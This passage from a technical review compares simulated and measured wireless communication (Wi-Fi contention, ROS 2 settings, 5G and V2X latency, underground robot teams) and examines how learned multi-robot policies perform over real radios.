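Contention may not account for all of TarMAC's 43.0 steps. Neither paper reports TarMAC's score over a perfect channel in the same game, so some of the shortfall could be poor learning. A test that reduced only the number of time slots gives better evidence of contention's effect. TarMAC then needed many more steps, but because CLOVER's agents sent less often, they learned only slightly more slowly. Even with the normal number of slots, CLOVER's agents learned to transmit in about 65% of steps and did about as well as agents that always transmitted. The teams had only three to five agents, and contention would presumably be worse with thirty.

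A model of the feedback can be very crude and still be useful. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (Agarwal, Asija and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that query a server over a shared network. As with the overfull queues that Yates and colleagues describe, asking too often makes the answers older. The training simulator replaces the network with one queue and one number, the probability that the packet at the front gets through in the current time slot. After training across a wide range of these probabilities, the policy, QNet, worked without retraining on real Wi-Fi with 5 to 50 agents and on cellular links with round trips between 0.07 and 0.83 seconds. The task is much simpler than driving, since an agent only decides whether to ask for a measurement, and the queue models the one effect that matters for that decision, the added delay from asking too often.

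### Simulating the robots and the network together

Co-simulation models the feedback between movement and communication in detail. A robot or traffic simulator moves the robots for a short interval and passes their positions and outgoing messages to a network simulator. The network simulator advances by the same interval, computes which robots transmit when and which packets fail, and returns the messages that arrived. The policies act on those messages, and the cycle repeats. Loss and delay then result from distance and message traffic, so researchers don't have to choose a loss rate.

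*Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test the independence assumption for delays. Simulated robots send reports to a server through one 5G base station, which decides every half millisecond which robots may transmit. A hand-written controller lets a robot send a new report once the last one has arrived and a minimum time has passed. The paper compares this controller's results over three network models: ns-3, a detailed simulator; Isaac-Net, the paper's own faster model; and a model that draws each delay at random from the delays Isaac-Net had produced. The random draws keep the overall distribution of delays and lose only their order. The table gives the message age, in seconds, that was exceeded 5% of the time.

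| Network model | 16 robots, report every 0.6 s | 16 robots, report every 0.2 s | 32 robots, report every 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect link | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Independent delays | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Isaac-Net | 0.86 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| ns-3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.94 |

Under light load (the first column), independent delays are as good as the detailed model. Under heavier load, they make information look fresher than it is. A robot with a poor link has one slow report after another (the correlation between successive delays is 0.86 to 0.94), so its information keeps getting older. Independent draws instead spread the slow reports over the whole team, so very old information (older than the ns-3 figure in the table) appeared only about a third as often as it should have.

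The network also changed what the robots did. In the second setting, they sent 19,200 reports over a perfect link but only about 11,000 over ns-3, because they were waiting for earlier reports to arrive. Yet the task score was almost the same under every model, including the perfect link, so comparing only scores would have hidden the network's effect. The robots spent at most 0.26% of their time in a hazard, so old information could do little harm in this task.

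Co-simulation is hard to use in learning because it is slow. Zhang, Han and colleagues measured about 1.6 million robot-steps per second for the physics alone on one graphics processor, where a robot-step moves one robot forward by a tenth of a second. Twelve parallel copies of ns-3 ran at only 2,100 to 2,900. Isaac-Net closes most of this gap by simulating thousands of networks at once on the same processor, and a simulation of about a million robots keeps 83% of its speed with the network included. The typical network delays it simulates are usually within about 10% of those in ns-3, although in two heavily loaded runs they were 45% and 61% too short. Isaac-Net covers robots that report to a server through a base station, not robots that talk directly to each other.

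Learning papers from 2025 and 2026 that use co-simulation are still hard to find. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for C-V2X RAT Selection* (2026) trains its agents in ns-3 coupled with the traffic simulator SUMO, with several copies running in parallel. The agents observe how busy the radio channels are and learn which radio a car should use for each message, not how the car should drive. *5G-NetBotSim* (Golmohammadi, Garuda and colleagues, 2026) connects simulated robots to working 5G software over a virtual radio. When one robot followed another at 2 metres, its average error was 0.558 metres with poor channel quality and 0.460 metres with good quality. The extra error appeared mostly in turns, where an outdated position is most misleading. The experiment involved no learning, and two robots hardly compete for a channel.

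Zhang, Han and colleagues trained a policy with the network included, but only for 30 rounds, to check that the software worked. Training one movement policy in a coupled simulator and another with independent losses, then running both on the same network, would settle how much the feedback matters. None of these papers reports that experiment.

### Agents on their own clocks

When all agents decide in step during training, the policy is trained on only one value of the time a message waits for the receiver's next decision. If one robot instead decides every 100 milliseconds and another every 101, the wait changes by a millisecond with each message and takes every value from 0 to 100 milliseconds within about ten seconds. At 30 metres per second, this wait causes a position error of up to 3 metres, which comes and goes even though the radio link hasn't changed.

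Synchronous simulation can also make communication look worse than it would be on real robots. If all simulated agents transmit at the start of each step, they compete for the channel at the same moment, which robots with unsynchronized clocks would partly avoid.

AgentComm-Bench, one of the few sources with numbers, found that navigation performance fell from 96.7% to 52.2% when agents' information was up to ten steps out of date. ResilientComm's duplicate messages brought it back up to 69.7%. Bansal and Gangwani explain that sending two copies improves the chance that one arrives in time. That works only if each copy gets its own random delay. If the sender's clock is slow, both copies are equally late, so this gain probably depends on the independence assumption again. The simulator also still moves all four agents at the same time and only gives them older information.

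Even work on very bad channels can assume regular timing. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers links that lose 90% of packets and tests both bursty and independent losses, but it synchronizes time slots across all agents. In CLOVER, contention can destroy a message, but messages that get through are always used exactly one step later.

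Lott and Honary's simulator has no common clock. Four robots on a grid visit ten targets, which they divide among themselves using hand-designed methods. Each robot wakes, acts and schedules its own next action. A move takes 1.5 to 1.7 seconds, and a message takes about 0.04 seconds. To avoid collisions, a robot announces the square it wants to enter, waits briefly for competing claims, and moves only if there are none. The wait is necessary because two robots may choose the same square before either has received the other's announcement.

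The simulation applied independent, burst and distance-dependent loss to the messages about targets, but not to the collision announcements. This is reasonable in a study of how well robots divide work, but it means that no simulated robot ever enters a square because a warning was lost.

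## What do real wireless links deliver to robots and vehicles?

Robots mostly use radios designed for phones, laptops and cars. Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022), in *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, found no wireless data standard made for autonomous robots. Many multi-robot algorithms need every message to arrive within one control step. Ordinary networks offer only "best-effort" delivery, which means there is no limit on how late a message may be, and it may not arrive at all.

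### How radios share a channel

In most Wi-Fi networks, devices decide when to transmit without a central controller. A device with something to send first listens to the channel. If the channel is busy, the device waits for silence and draws a random number, from 0 to 15 in common versions of Wi-Fi. It counts down by one for every 9 microseconds of silence, pauses whenever another device transmits, and transmits when it reaches zero. With few active devices, the wait is short. But nothing limits how often the countdown can pause, so, as Gielis and colleagues point out, latency has no upper bound. The share of messages that get through also falls as robots join the network.

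Two devices that draw the same number transmit at the same time, and usually neither message is received. Two robots separated by a wall may not detect each other's signals, so their transmissions can collide at a third robot that is in range of both.

Wi-Fi repairs most of these losses when a message has a single addressee. The receiver returns a short acknowledgement. If none arrives, the sender doubles the range from which it draws its random wait and tries again, typically making up to seven attempts. If each attempt failed independently with probability 0.2, all seven would fail for about one message in 78,000. But each retry takes channel time from other robots and delays the messages queued behind it, so the software gets fewer losses but more variable latency. And if a robot has just driven behind a wall, all seven attempts can fail within about a hundredth of a second.

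Wi-Fi doesn't retry broadcasts, because acknowledgements from all the receivers would collide and the sender has no list of who should have answered. If ten robots within range of each other all have a broadcast waiting at the same instant, as happens when agents act in step, each draws one of 16 random backoff numbers. A given broadcast avoids a collision only if none of the other nine robots drew the same number, which has a probability of (15/16)⁹, or about 0.56. The other 44% collide, and the robots don't resend them.

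In a cellular network, the base station decides which device transmits. A device with new data requests a slot, waits for the base station to grant it, and sends without competing with other devices. This works much better with many devices, but the request takes time, and messages still queue when the network is busy. Traffic between two robots normally goes up to the base station, through the operator's network and back down, even if the robots are a metre apart. Gielis and colleagues put the access latency of 4G at about 50 milliseconds. They also warned that drones may fly above the area the antennas serve. 5G has a low-latency service, but few networks offered it in 2022.

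### What robot software adds

ROS 2, the most widely used open-source robot middleware, passes messages between programs and between robots, and can add its own acknowledgements to Wi-Fi's. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it with two laptops and a Wi-Fi router. In some runs, the researchers deliberately dropped a set share of packets above the Wi-Fi layer, so Wi-Fi couldn't resend them. The table shows how many messages arrived with ROS 2's acknowledgements turned off.

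| Link | 33 KB messages | 165 KB messages | 330 KB messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, nothing dropped | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Wi-Fi, 0.1% of packets dropped | 97% | 85% | 73% |
| Wi-Fi, 1% of packets dropped | 77% | 28% | 9% |

A 330-kilobyte message takes about 220 packets, and the receiver needs all of them. If 99% of packets arrive, the whole message arrives with probability 0.99²²⁰, or about 11%, which is close to the measured 9%. The same link can therefore lose 1% of packets and 91% of messages. Learned messages are usually much smaller. A vector of 32 numbers takes 128 bytes and fits in one packet, though it may have to share the link with maps and images.

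Turning on acknowledgements made delivery worse under ROS 2's default settings, because the sender checks only every three seconds which messages are missing. With 1% of packets dropped and 32-kilobyte messages sent 30 times a second, only 1.3 messages a second arrived. Lee and colleagues then cut messages into packet-sized pieces, checked for losses at twice the message rate and limited how many old messages the sender stores. With those settings, 30 messages a second arrived even at 20% packet loss, for sizes up to 256 kilobytes, at an average latency of 44 milliseconds or less. Much of the poor delivery that looks like a radio problem may therefore come from configuration.

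The limit on stored messages affects how quickly a link recovers from an outage. In its strictest delivery mode, ROS 2 keeps every unacknowledged message, up to that limit, and sends them all when the link returns. In this test, where each message was 231 kilobytes, a ten-second outage could leave up to 300 messages waiting, or about 69 megabytes. With the default limit, the backlog congested the link, and the rate of arriving messages fell as low as 5 a second and stayed low for a long time. With a limit of ten messages, the link recovered quickly. The smaller limit drops up to 290 of the 300 messages, but a robot that needs only its neighbour's current position would not use them.

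The laptops stood still and had no other robots to compete with. *Performance Comparison of ROS2 Middlewares for Multi-robot Mesh Networks in Planetary Exploration* (2024) tested an outdoor mesh in which one rover drove among buildings at 0.5 metres per second, a second rover acted as a relay, and a fixed "lander" received the messages. As the first rover lost its direct links, the network had to find a new route, and the connection typically broke between 60 and 90 seconds into a two-minute run. The rover sent a message every half second, but with ROS 2's default communication software the gap between arrivals reached 50 seconds. Zenoh, an alternative, cut the average delay by 76%.

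Some of that delay came from overload. At the start of a run, the link from rover to lander carried only 164 kilobits per second, but sending 16-kilobyte messages twice a second takes about 256. The test's larger messages, up to 64 kilobytes, were bound to pile up. It took 136 attempts to get the planned 105 successful runs, and the published averages leave out the failures.

Despite such results, *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) describes robotics research on wireless networking as "comparatively limited".

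### 5G at the roadside

The largest of these measurements comes from the University of Waterloo in Canada, where 14 sensor nodes on light poles detect road users and report them to a cloud server over a commercial 5G network. Yang, Ning and colleagues logged 839,951 messages in about 100 minutes (*Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments*, 2025). The 5G part of the delay averaged 28.3 milliseconds and was at most 42.1 milliseconds for 99% of messages. It exceeded 60 milliseconds for 0.054% of messages and 200 milliseconds for fewer than 0.01%.

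Processing the sensor data on the node takes another 52.1 milliseconds on average, so the information is about 80 milliseconds old when it reaches the cloud. For about 99% of messages, the total was below 100 milliseconds. These totals exclude the second trip over the radio network that would carry the information to a car. The nodes are also stationary, so they don't leave coverage or switch base stations.

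*CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the same deployment in different weather, by day (10:00 to 16:00, when the network is busy) and by night (01:00 to 05:00). Each node sent 1 to 12 kilobytes ten times a second. The latencies below exclude processing time on the node.

| Weather and time | Mean | 99% arrive within | Over 100 ms | Over 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, night | 28.8 ms | 42.6 ms | 0.083% | 0.007% |
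| Clear, day | 32.2 ms | 49.8 ms | 0.162% | 0.042% |
| Rain, night | 28.2 ms | 43.0 ms | 0.133% | 0.049% |
| Rain, day | 32.4 ms | 51.4 ms | 0.308% | 0.109% |
| Snow, night | 28.7 ms | 47.0 ms | 0.064% | 0.007% |
| Snow, day | 31.7 ms | 54.1 ms | 0.421% | 0.139% |

The mean delay was only 3 milliseconds higher on a snowy day than on a clear night, but the share of messages that took over 200 milliseconds was 20 times as high. Each node would send such a message about every 72 seconds on average on a snowy day, compared with every 24 minutes on a clear night. Time of day affected the mean more than weather did, and snow made little difference at night. Even on clear nights, 0.182% of messages took more than 60 milliseconds, over three times the share in the 100-minute log, so that log seems to come from an unusually good period.

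Drawing simulated delays from a normal distribution would make these long delays far too rare. Ning and colleagues use one as a practical approximation when deciding how long the cloud should wait for late nodes, though their system can still use messages that miss the deadline, with less weight. On clear days the standard deviation is 9.4 milliseconds, so a latency of 100 milliseconds is more than seven standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, a node sending ten messages a second would exceed 100 milliseconds about once in 11,000 years, but the real nodes did so about once a minute. The percentages don't show whether late messages came in runs.

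Message size had a much larger effect than weather. Lists of detected objects (1 to 2 kilobytes) took 24.2 milliseconds on average and trimmed laser scans (30 to 40 kilobytes) took 44.3 milliseconds, with no losses in either case. Pairs of compressed camera images (500 to 600 kilobytes) took 2.2 seconds on average, and 63.75% were lost. On this network, a cooperative method that shares images would fail, but one that shares object lists would get most of them in time.

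*CICV5G* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured delays from a moving car rather than fixed light poles. The team drove around test roads at Tongji University in Shanghai and collected over 300,000 records of how long a message took to reach the cloud and return. Where coverage was good, the round trip averaged about 18 milliseconds, less than the one-way trip in Waterloo, but single delays ranged from 11 to 694 milliseconds. Speed made no clear difference up to 80 kilometres per hour, but long delays were up to 180 times as common with a weak signal as with a strong one. In the rural zone, the car sometimes lost its connection. Sending 100 messages a second instead of 10 to 33 raised the average from about 19 to 28 milliseconds, probably because of queuing.

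### Direct radio between vehicles and the roadside

Vehicles can bypass an operator's network by transmitting directly. Europe's ITS-G5 does this with a vehicle version of Wi-Fi, in a band reserved for road traffic. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) compared ITS-G5 with 5G in the MASA Living Lab, a network of public and test roads in Modena, Italy. A car drove laps averaging 30 kilometres per hour and sent every packet of a video stream over both radios at once. Packets typically took 2 to 3 milliseconds over ITS-G5 and 18 to 20 over 5G. ITS-G5 was faster for 96.7% of the packets compared.

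Direct radio delivered almost all packets near roadside units, but delivery dropped abruptly where buildings blocked the line of sight. 5G coverage was more even along the route, although delivery fell to about 90% at some intersections and between tall buildings, and part of the route had gaps in the connection. Cauchi and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

The test conditions favoured both technologies. Modena has many roadside units linked by optical fibre, and a packet counted as delivered if any of them received it, whereas a message from one car to another has only one receiver. The cellular channel carried little other traffic, because only one test car was streaming and few people in Italy used 5G. Radio latency was a small part of the total delay, since the camera, video coding and display added 150 to 160 milliseconds in a laboratory test.

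Direct radio did equally well at an intersection in Dresden, Germany. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen et al., 2025) reports an average one-way delay of 3.0 milliseconds and a maximum of 5.0, measured with clocks synchronized by satellite. The messages contained vehicle positions or lists of detected objects, and some travelled more than a kilometre with a clear line of sight.

Delays could exceed the observed maximum of 5 milliseconds. That figure comes from just over 2,700 messages in three hours, or one every four seconds, so the messages hardly competed with each other. A junction with a hundred transmitting cars would be a much harder test. The sample is also small enough to miss rare delays. If one message in 2,500 were very late, a sample of 2,700 would have about a one-in-three chance of including none. The delay figures also leave out any lost messages.

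### Robot teams underground

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research competition that ended in 2021, had the hardest conditions in these reports. Teams of robots searched tunnels, underground buildings and caves for objects and reported what they found to one human supervisor at the entrance. Rock and concrete block radio signals. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), by the team that won the final, a relay radio on the floor of a straight tunnel reached about 100 metres in near-ideal conditions, a tenth of the range in Dresden. Signal strength could be misleading in tunnels, so a human decided where the robots should drop their relays.

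*ACHORD* (Saboia, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports outage times for Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In a one-hour test in a limestone mine, six robots dropped 13 relay radios. One robot still went 813 seconds without getting any data to the base, and even the best-connected robot had a good connection for only 16 of the 60 minutes. On the three days of the final, the longest gaps were 49, 1,058 and 98 seconds. The second took up more than half of a 30-minute run.

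Long gaps in contact were partly deliberate, because a robot that never leaves radio range explores very little. CoSTAR's robots turned back when more than 300 kilobytes of unsent data had built up, and resumed exploring once it fell below 200. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a later report on the same team's system, describes a rule that makes a robot retrace its steps after ten minutes out of range. When one robot got stuck beyond radio range, another came close enough to collect its data and carry it back. Robots returning to coverage also clogged the network with old messages, a problem that Lee and colleagues later measured.

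Team MARBLE, which came third, had each robot broadcast its status every second without waiting for acknowledgements (*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, 2023). Every broadcast contained the full list of objects found so far and the latest data from neighbouring robots, so one successful message made up for all the lost ones. Temporal message control does nearly the opposite, transmitting mainly when something has changed.

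Sending data repeatedly works only when the data is small. Biggie and McGuire (2022), in *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments*, estimate that sending full maps every second would have taken 5.4 gigabytes. MARBLE sent only the changed parts of its maps, gave object reports priority over them, and needed 125 megabytes for the whole hour. It also chose mesh software that reconnected in about 1 second instead of 10, because two robots might be in line of sight only briefly. Each robot prioritized only its own traffic, so one robot's video could still delay another's urgent report.

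*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that Team CSIRO Data61 went further and stopped trying to build a network that reached everywhere. Instead, it made its robots independent enough to operate out of range and return. All these teams could tolerate lost communication because their robots navigated with their own sensors, so an outage only delayed a map or a report. A learned policy that relies on a neighbour's message ten times a second has no such fallback unless its designers build one in.

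### Assumed and measured

Simulated channels can be harsher than real ones. The harshest setting in AgentComm-Bench drops 80% of small messages, far more than is typically lost on the roads above. The main features missing from the simulated channels are loss that grows with message size and silences that last for minutes. The table also includes a simulation of cloud-controlled cars that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of unrealistic delays.

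| | Assumed in simulations | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Typical latency | Usually zero; a normal distribution around 40 ms for cloud-controlled cars | 2–3 ms by direct vehicle radio (Cauchi and colleagues); 28–32 ms from roadside to cloud by 5G (Ning and colleagues) |
| Very late messages | Almost none with normally distributed delays; every message 500 ms late at AgentComm-Bench's harshest setting | 0.007–0.139% over 200 ms by 5G (Ning and colleagues); round trips of up to 694 ms in good coverage (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) |
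| Loss of small messages | Usually none; up to 80% in stress tests | None for object lists by 5G (Ning and colleagues) |
| Loss of large messages | Usually the same as for small ones | 64% for pairs of images by 5G (Ning and colleagues); 91% for 330 KB messages by Wi-Fi with 1% of packets dropped (Lee and colleagues) |
| Longest silence | About 6 seconds in an hour on Lott and Honary's burst channel, at 40% loss and ten messages a second | 49 to 1,058 seconds underground, depending on the run (Saboia and colleagues) |

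## What happens when a learned policy runs on robots with their own radios?

Measurements of radio links don't show how late messages change a robot's movements. Tests of policies over real networks can also be done without robots. In *CALF*, Purves and Liò (2026) ran a policy on one computer and a simulated task on another, connected by Wi-Fi. Policies trained without delays lost 40 to 80% of their performance on realistic networks, but each test had a single agent and no possibility of a physical collision.

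Few researchers have run a learned policy on several robots that exchange its messages by radio, though this is necessary to see whether bad links cause collisions. Agarwal and colleagues, who developed the QNet policy, noted in 2025 that most studies of communication between learning agents use only simulators. The most informative experiment is still a 2021 one from the University of Cambridge, because it introduced the differences between simulation and reality one at a time.

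### Five robots and a narrow gap

Blumenkamp and colleagues had five wheeled robots start in a cross formation, drive through a narrow gap in a wall and form up again on the other side. Each robot knew its own position and goal but learned about the other robots only from their messages, which encoded the sender's position, the direction to its goal and a predicted position based on its velocity. The robots could move in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The policy needed only one exchange of messages per decision and ignored messages from robots more than 2 metres away.

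Blumenkamp and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator where all robots acted in sync and every message arrived instantly. They then ran it in that simulator and on real robots, with 192 episodes per condition (16 sets of start and goal positions, 12 times each). An episode was a success if all five robots reached their goals without hitting the wall or coming within 0.32 metres of each other. The median times below cover successful episodes only, and the numbers of failures are calculated from the percentages.

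| Condition | Success rate | Failures out of 192 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 8 | 6.3 s |
| Real robots, one policy on a central computer | 90.1% | 19 | 9.1 s |
| Separate processes on the central computer | 85.9% | 27 | 9.1 s |
| Onboard, messages through a Wi-Fi router | 59.4% | 78 | 9.8 s |
| Onboard, messages over an ad hoc network | 70.3% | 57 | 9.9 s |

Moving from simulated to real robots lowered the success rate by 5.7 percentage points. Messages were still perfect at this stage, so Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute the drop to robot dynamics, meaning limits on real motion that the simulator left out. Giving each robot its own process and clock lowered the rate by another 4.2 points, but that is only eight more failures and could be chance.

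The largest drop came when the policies moved onto the robots and their messages went over the air. It was 26.5 points with the router and 15.6 points with the ad hoc network. Radio thus accounts for about 73% of the total fall from simulation in the first case and 61% in the second. (The paper's closing text puts the difference between the central computer and the ad hoc network at 22 points, but its table gives 19.8.)

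This split is approximate. Commands from the central computer already reached the robots by Wi-Fi, so the 5.7 points may include a little radio delay. Moving the policy onto the robots also replaced the PC with a Raspberry Pi on each robot. Running on separate clocks may do more harm when messages are late, in which case asynchrony causes some of the apparent effect of radio.

A separate simulation supports the radio explanation, however. When Blumenkamp and colleagues added message delays to the simulator, the success rate fell sharply but the time to finish changed much less. The real robots followed the same pattern. Replacing simulated robots with real ones added 2.8 of the 3.6 extra seconds, but most of the extra failures appeared only when the robots used the radio. Blumenkamp and colleagues conclude that robot dynamics slowed the team, and that late messages made the robots less responsive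 and caused collisions.

The ad hoc network did better than the router, probably because of lower contention. The robots' messages shared the router's network with position data from the tracking system, but in the ad hoc arrangement they went over a second radio on each robot. The advantage may come from having two networks rather than from sending messages directly. A test with a second router on its own channel would settle this.

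Two further ad hoc runs changed which messages the robots used. With no distance limit, success was 66.7%, so the extra information didn't help. The policy had never received a teammate's message from beyond 2 metres during training. With a limit that varied randomly around 2 metres, success was 62.5%. Both results are close enough to 70.3% that chance could explain the differences.

### Tuning the network

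The 70.3% comes from a network that Blumenkamp and colleagues had already tuned. They tested the settings on five Raspberry Pis placed 2 to 10 metres apart in the same laboratory. With the default settings and 200 messages a second, only 44% of messages arrived. Even at 20 messages a second, delays varied widely and could exceed the time between decisions. Three changes improved the network's performance.

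| Setting | Default | After tuning | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing | A separate copy for each receiver | One broadcast for everyone | With five robots, one transmission replaces four |
| Wi-Fi retries | Up to 7 | 1 | A failed message blocks the channel for less time |
| Acknowledgements in the robot software | Receivers confirm messages that arrive | No confirmations | Fewer packets compete for the channel |

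Since broadcasts get no retries, the lower retry limit presumably affects only the remaining traffic to single robots. The researchers left on the software's other methods of reporting missing messages. They also chose a newer Wi-Fi adapter with a wider channel and used a firewall to keep the robots' messages off the router's network.

After tuning, about 84% of messages arrived within 20 milliseconds, up from 44%, and the rest never arrived. The improvement is partly due to lighter traffic, since the tuned test used 60 messages a second, roughly the load during an episode. The tuned settings lose some messages in exchange for shorter delays, which suits this policy because a message more than about 50 milliseconds late could miss the decision it was meant for.

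A loss rate of 16% is still high for a team of five. If losses are independent and all four teammates are in range, a robot receives all four messages with probability 0.84⁴, or about 50%. A short-term buffer covers some of the losses, but once a teammate's last message has expired, the policy adds up the remaining messages as if that teammate were not there. In training, a message was missing only when the teammate was more than 2 metres away, but on the real robots, the teammate could be right beside the receiver in the gap.

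### Better radios and slower decisions

In *NeuroMesh*, Zhou, Shetye and colleagues (2026) adapted the Cambridge policy for three ground robots that have to turn to drive in a new direction. Each robot drove to its own target while avoiding the other two. The robots estimated their positions with their own sensors and exchanged messages over mesh radios, so this test depended less on outside equipment than the Cambridge one. The policy succeeded in 80% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones.

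Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between 60% and 80% mainly to motion control. The robots often turned at the wrong speed, and they reached 60% only with corrections during the runs. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and if there were only five, a single run would account for the gap.

The radio measurements make their explanation plausible. Three robots moving indoors, 1 to 7 metres apart, exchanged 128-byte control messages using Zenoh, the communication software that also did well in the outdoor rover test. The messages took 4.8 milliseconds on average, and only 0.3% were lost. Fast DDS, the software used in Cambridge, lost 2.1% on the same radios. But Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the Cambridge comparison with a central computer, so it is unknown how much of the 20-point gap comes from the radio.

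The same link was far too slow for large messages. When the robots shared 3.15-megabyte packages of processed camera data, latency rose to 2.7 seconds and losses to 10.9%. The other communication software failed completely at this size. Larger teams would also strain the link. In an emulation with wired computers and simulated interference, each link carried 200 small messages a second with 10 robots but only about 95 with 50.

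NeuroMesh also includes an outdoor test in which five robots used messages to divide five goals among themselves. The share of goals covered rose from 87.12% with 40-byte messages to 93.92% with 128-byte messages, and hardly changed at 256 bytes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20 runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, which at five goals each can only produce whole percentages. Some of the data may come from simulation.

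Another way to deal with delay is to use messages only for less urgent decisions. Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026) did this in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, with four quadrotors that had to form a series of shapes. Once a second, a learned planner on each drone exchanges messages with its neighbours to work out which drone goes where, and picks the next point to fly to. A separate controller, running 160 times a second, steers the drone toward that point and uses control barrier functions to keep a safe distance from nearby drones. For this it relies on the drones' positions, which an external camera system supplied in these tests, rather than on the planner's messages.

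One exchange of messages took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 1 millisecond for the neural network's computation. Each plan needs two exchanges, and the drone waits for all its neighbours each time. A plan took 51 milliseconds on the fastest drone and 134 on the slowest. At the maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second, a drone moves less than 7 centimetres in 134 milliseconds. The drones formed all the shapes safely, in about the same time as in simulation.

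Goarin and colleagues tested longer delays in simulation, using ten quadrotors that flew at up to 2 metres per second and planned twice a second. Delays of up to 0.2 seconds per plan made the drones 3.8% slower in one task and 5.5% slower in another. A delay of 0.6 seconds, which is longer than the interval between plans, made them 32% and 39% slower. All messages had the same delay and none were lost. Lost messages would be a harder test for this planner because it waits for every neighbour. If a message never arrived, the drone would have to keep flying toward its old point or continue without that neighbour's information.

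### Real robots without a real communication test

Some robot experiments hardly test communication. The Robotarium, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets researchers anywhere upload code and run it on a group of small wheeled robots. A camera above the arena tracks every robot, and the user's code runs on a central server, which "essentially remote controls the robots" by sending them velocities over Wi-Fi (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016, *The Robotarium*). Agents in the user's code can exchange data within the server, without a radio link.

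The server also runs a safety filter. For each pair of robots, it computes

h = (distance between the robots)² − (minimum safe distance)²

and changes the requested velocities if h would otherwise fall too fast toward zero. This protects the robots from faulty or malicious code. It also means that a policy can request dangerous movements and still finish without a collision.

In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this testbed to compare four learning algorithms on eight team tasks. They ran 160 benchmark experiments on the real robots and recorded no collisions. This was mostly due to the filter, which was on in every task. The training penalty for a collision was zero, so training gave the policies no incentive to avoid collisions themselves. In most tasks, the policies also received the positions of all the other robots directly.

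The experiments show that a policy can behave differently on real robots for reasons unrelated to radio. In a chase task, the policy trained with the PQN algorithm caught the prey an average of 4.4 times per run in simulation but 1.4 times on the robots. The policy trained with another algorithm, QMIX, averaged 0.4 catches in simulation and 3.6 on the robots. Each average covers only five runs, so chance played a part, but Jain and colleagues also saw small differences in position grow after changing the prey's behaviour. Without steps like those in the Cambridge experiment, researchers could easily blame the network for such differences.

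The robots in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) were much more independent. Two robots acted out collecting parts from two machines and taking them to a drop-off area. A laptop simulated the machines, and the robots didn't physically pick anything up. Each robot worked out its own position, ran its own copy of the policy and sent its position, velocity and load status to the other over Wi-Fi. But each had laser scanners covering its full surroundings, so it could still detect the other if a message failed to arrive.

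The robots did not collide with each other in seven one-minute runs at up to 0.5 metres per second, although one robot lightly touched a box. Seven minutes is very little evidence. If the risk was constant, robots that collided once every 2.3 minutes on average would still go seven minutes without a collision about 5% of the time.

Abdalwhab and colleagues varied how often the policy issued a new command, but they don't report the latency or loss of the Wi-Fi link. In simulation, more frequent commands improved performance. On the real robots, performance in one layout improved when the rate rose from 20 commands a second, the rate used in training, to 40, then fell at higher rates. In the other layout, every increase reduced performance slightly. The laser scanners update only 34 times a second, so a faster policy often acts on the same scan twice. Abdalwhab and colleagues mention communication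 as another source of delay, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other sources.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained robots to build structures from blocks and ramps, working as one team or as two competing ones. The abstract reports that a new training method improved "Sim2Real performance" by 20%, but that figure compares results in a second, more realistic simulator. The paper calls the gap between the two simulators the sim-to-real gap "for simplicity". The results from real robots are only qualitative, such as a robot blocking the other team's building site.

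These results are more relevant to asynchrony than to radio. All robots finish each action at the same moment in the training simulator, but in the more realistic one, as on real robots, some actions take longer than others, and each robot starts its next action only after finishing its last. Success in the cooperative task fell from 97% in the training simulator to 47% in the more realistic one, a much larger drop than the 4.2 points caused by separate clocks in Cambridge. One likely reason is that a single action, such as moving forward by one block, can take about a second, so the robots can get far out of step. The second simulator also models motion in more detail, which may explain part of the drop.

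Some experiments include safeguards against crashes. In *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025), two small drones used a learned policy to chase a third. The pursuers and the evader flew at different altitudes so that a capture would not cause a collision, and a drone paused briefly if another came too close. Because of these precautions, the flights can't show whether the policy itself avoids collisions.

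One way to compare these tests is to ask whether anything else could keep the robots apart if all messages between them stopped.

| Test | How the agents' messages travel | What else could keep the robots apart |
|---|---|---|
| Five robots in a gap (Blumenkamp and colleagues) | Wi-Fi, ad hoc or through a router | Nothing |
| Three ground robots (Zhou and colleagues) | Mesh radio | Nothing described |
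| Four quadrotors (Goarin and colleagues) | Wireless exchange between the drones | A controller with the neighbours' positions |
| Two factory robots (Abdalwhab and colleagues) | Wi-Fi | Laser scanners |
| Robotarium teams (Jain and colleagues) | Inside the central server | A safety filter with camera positions |

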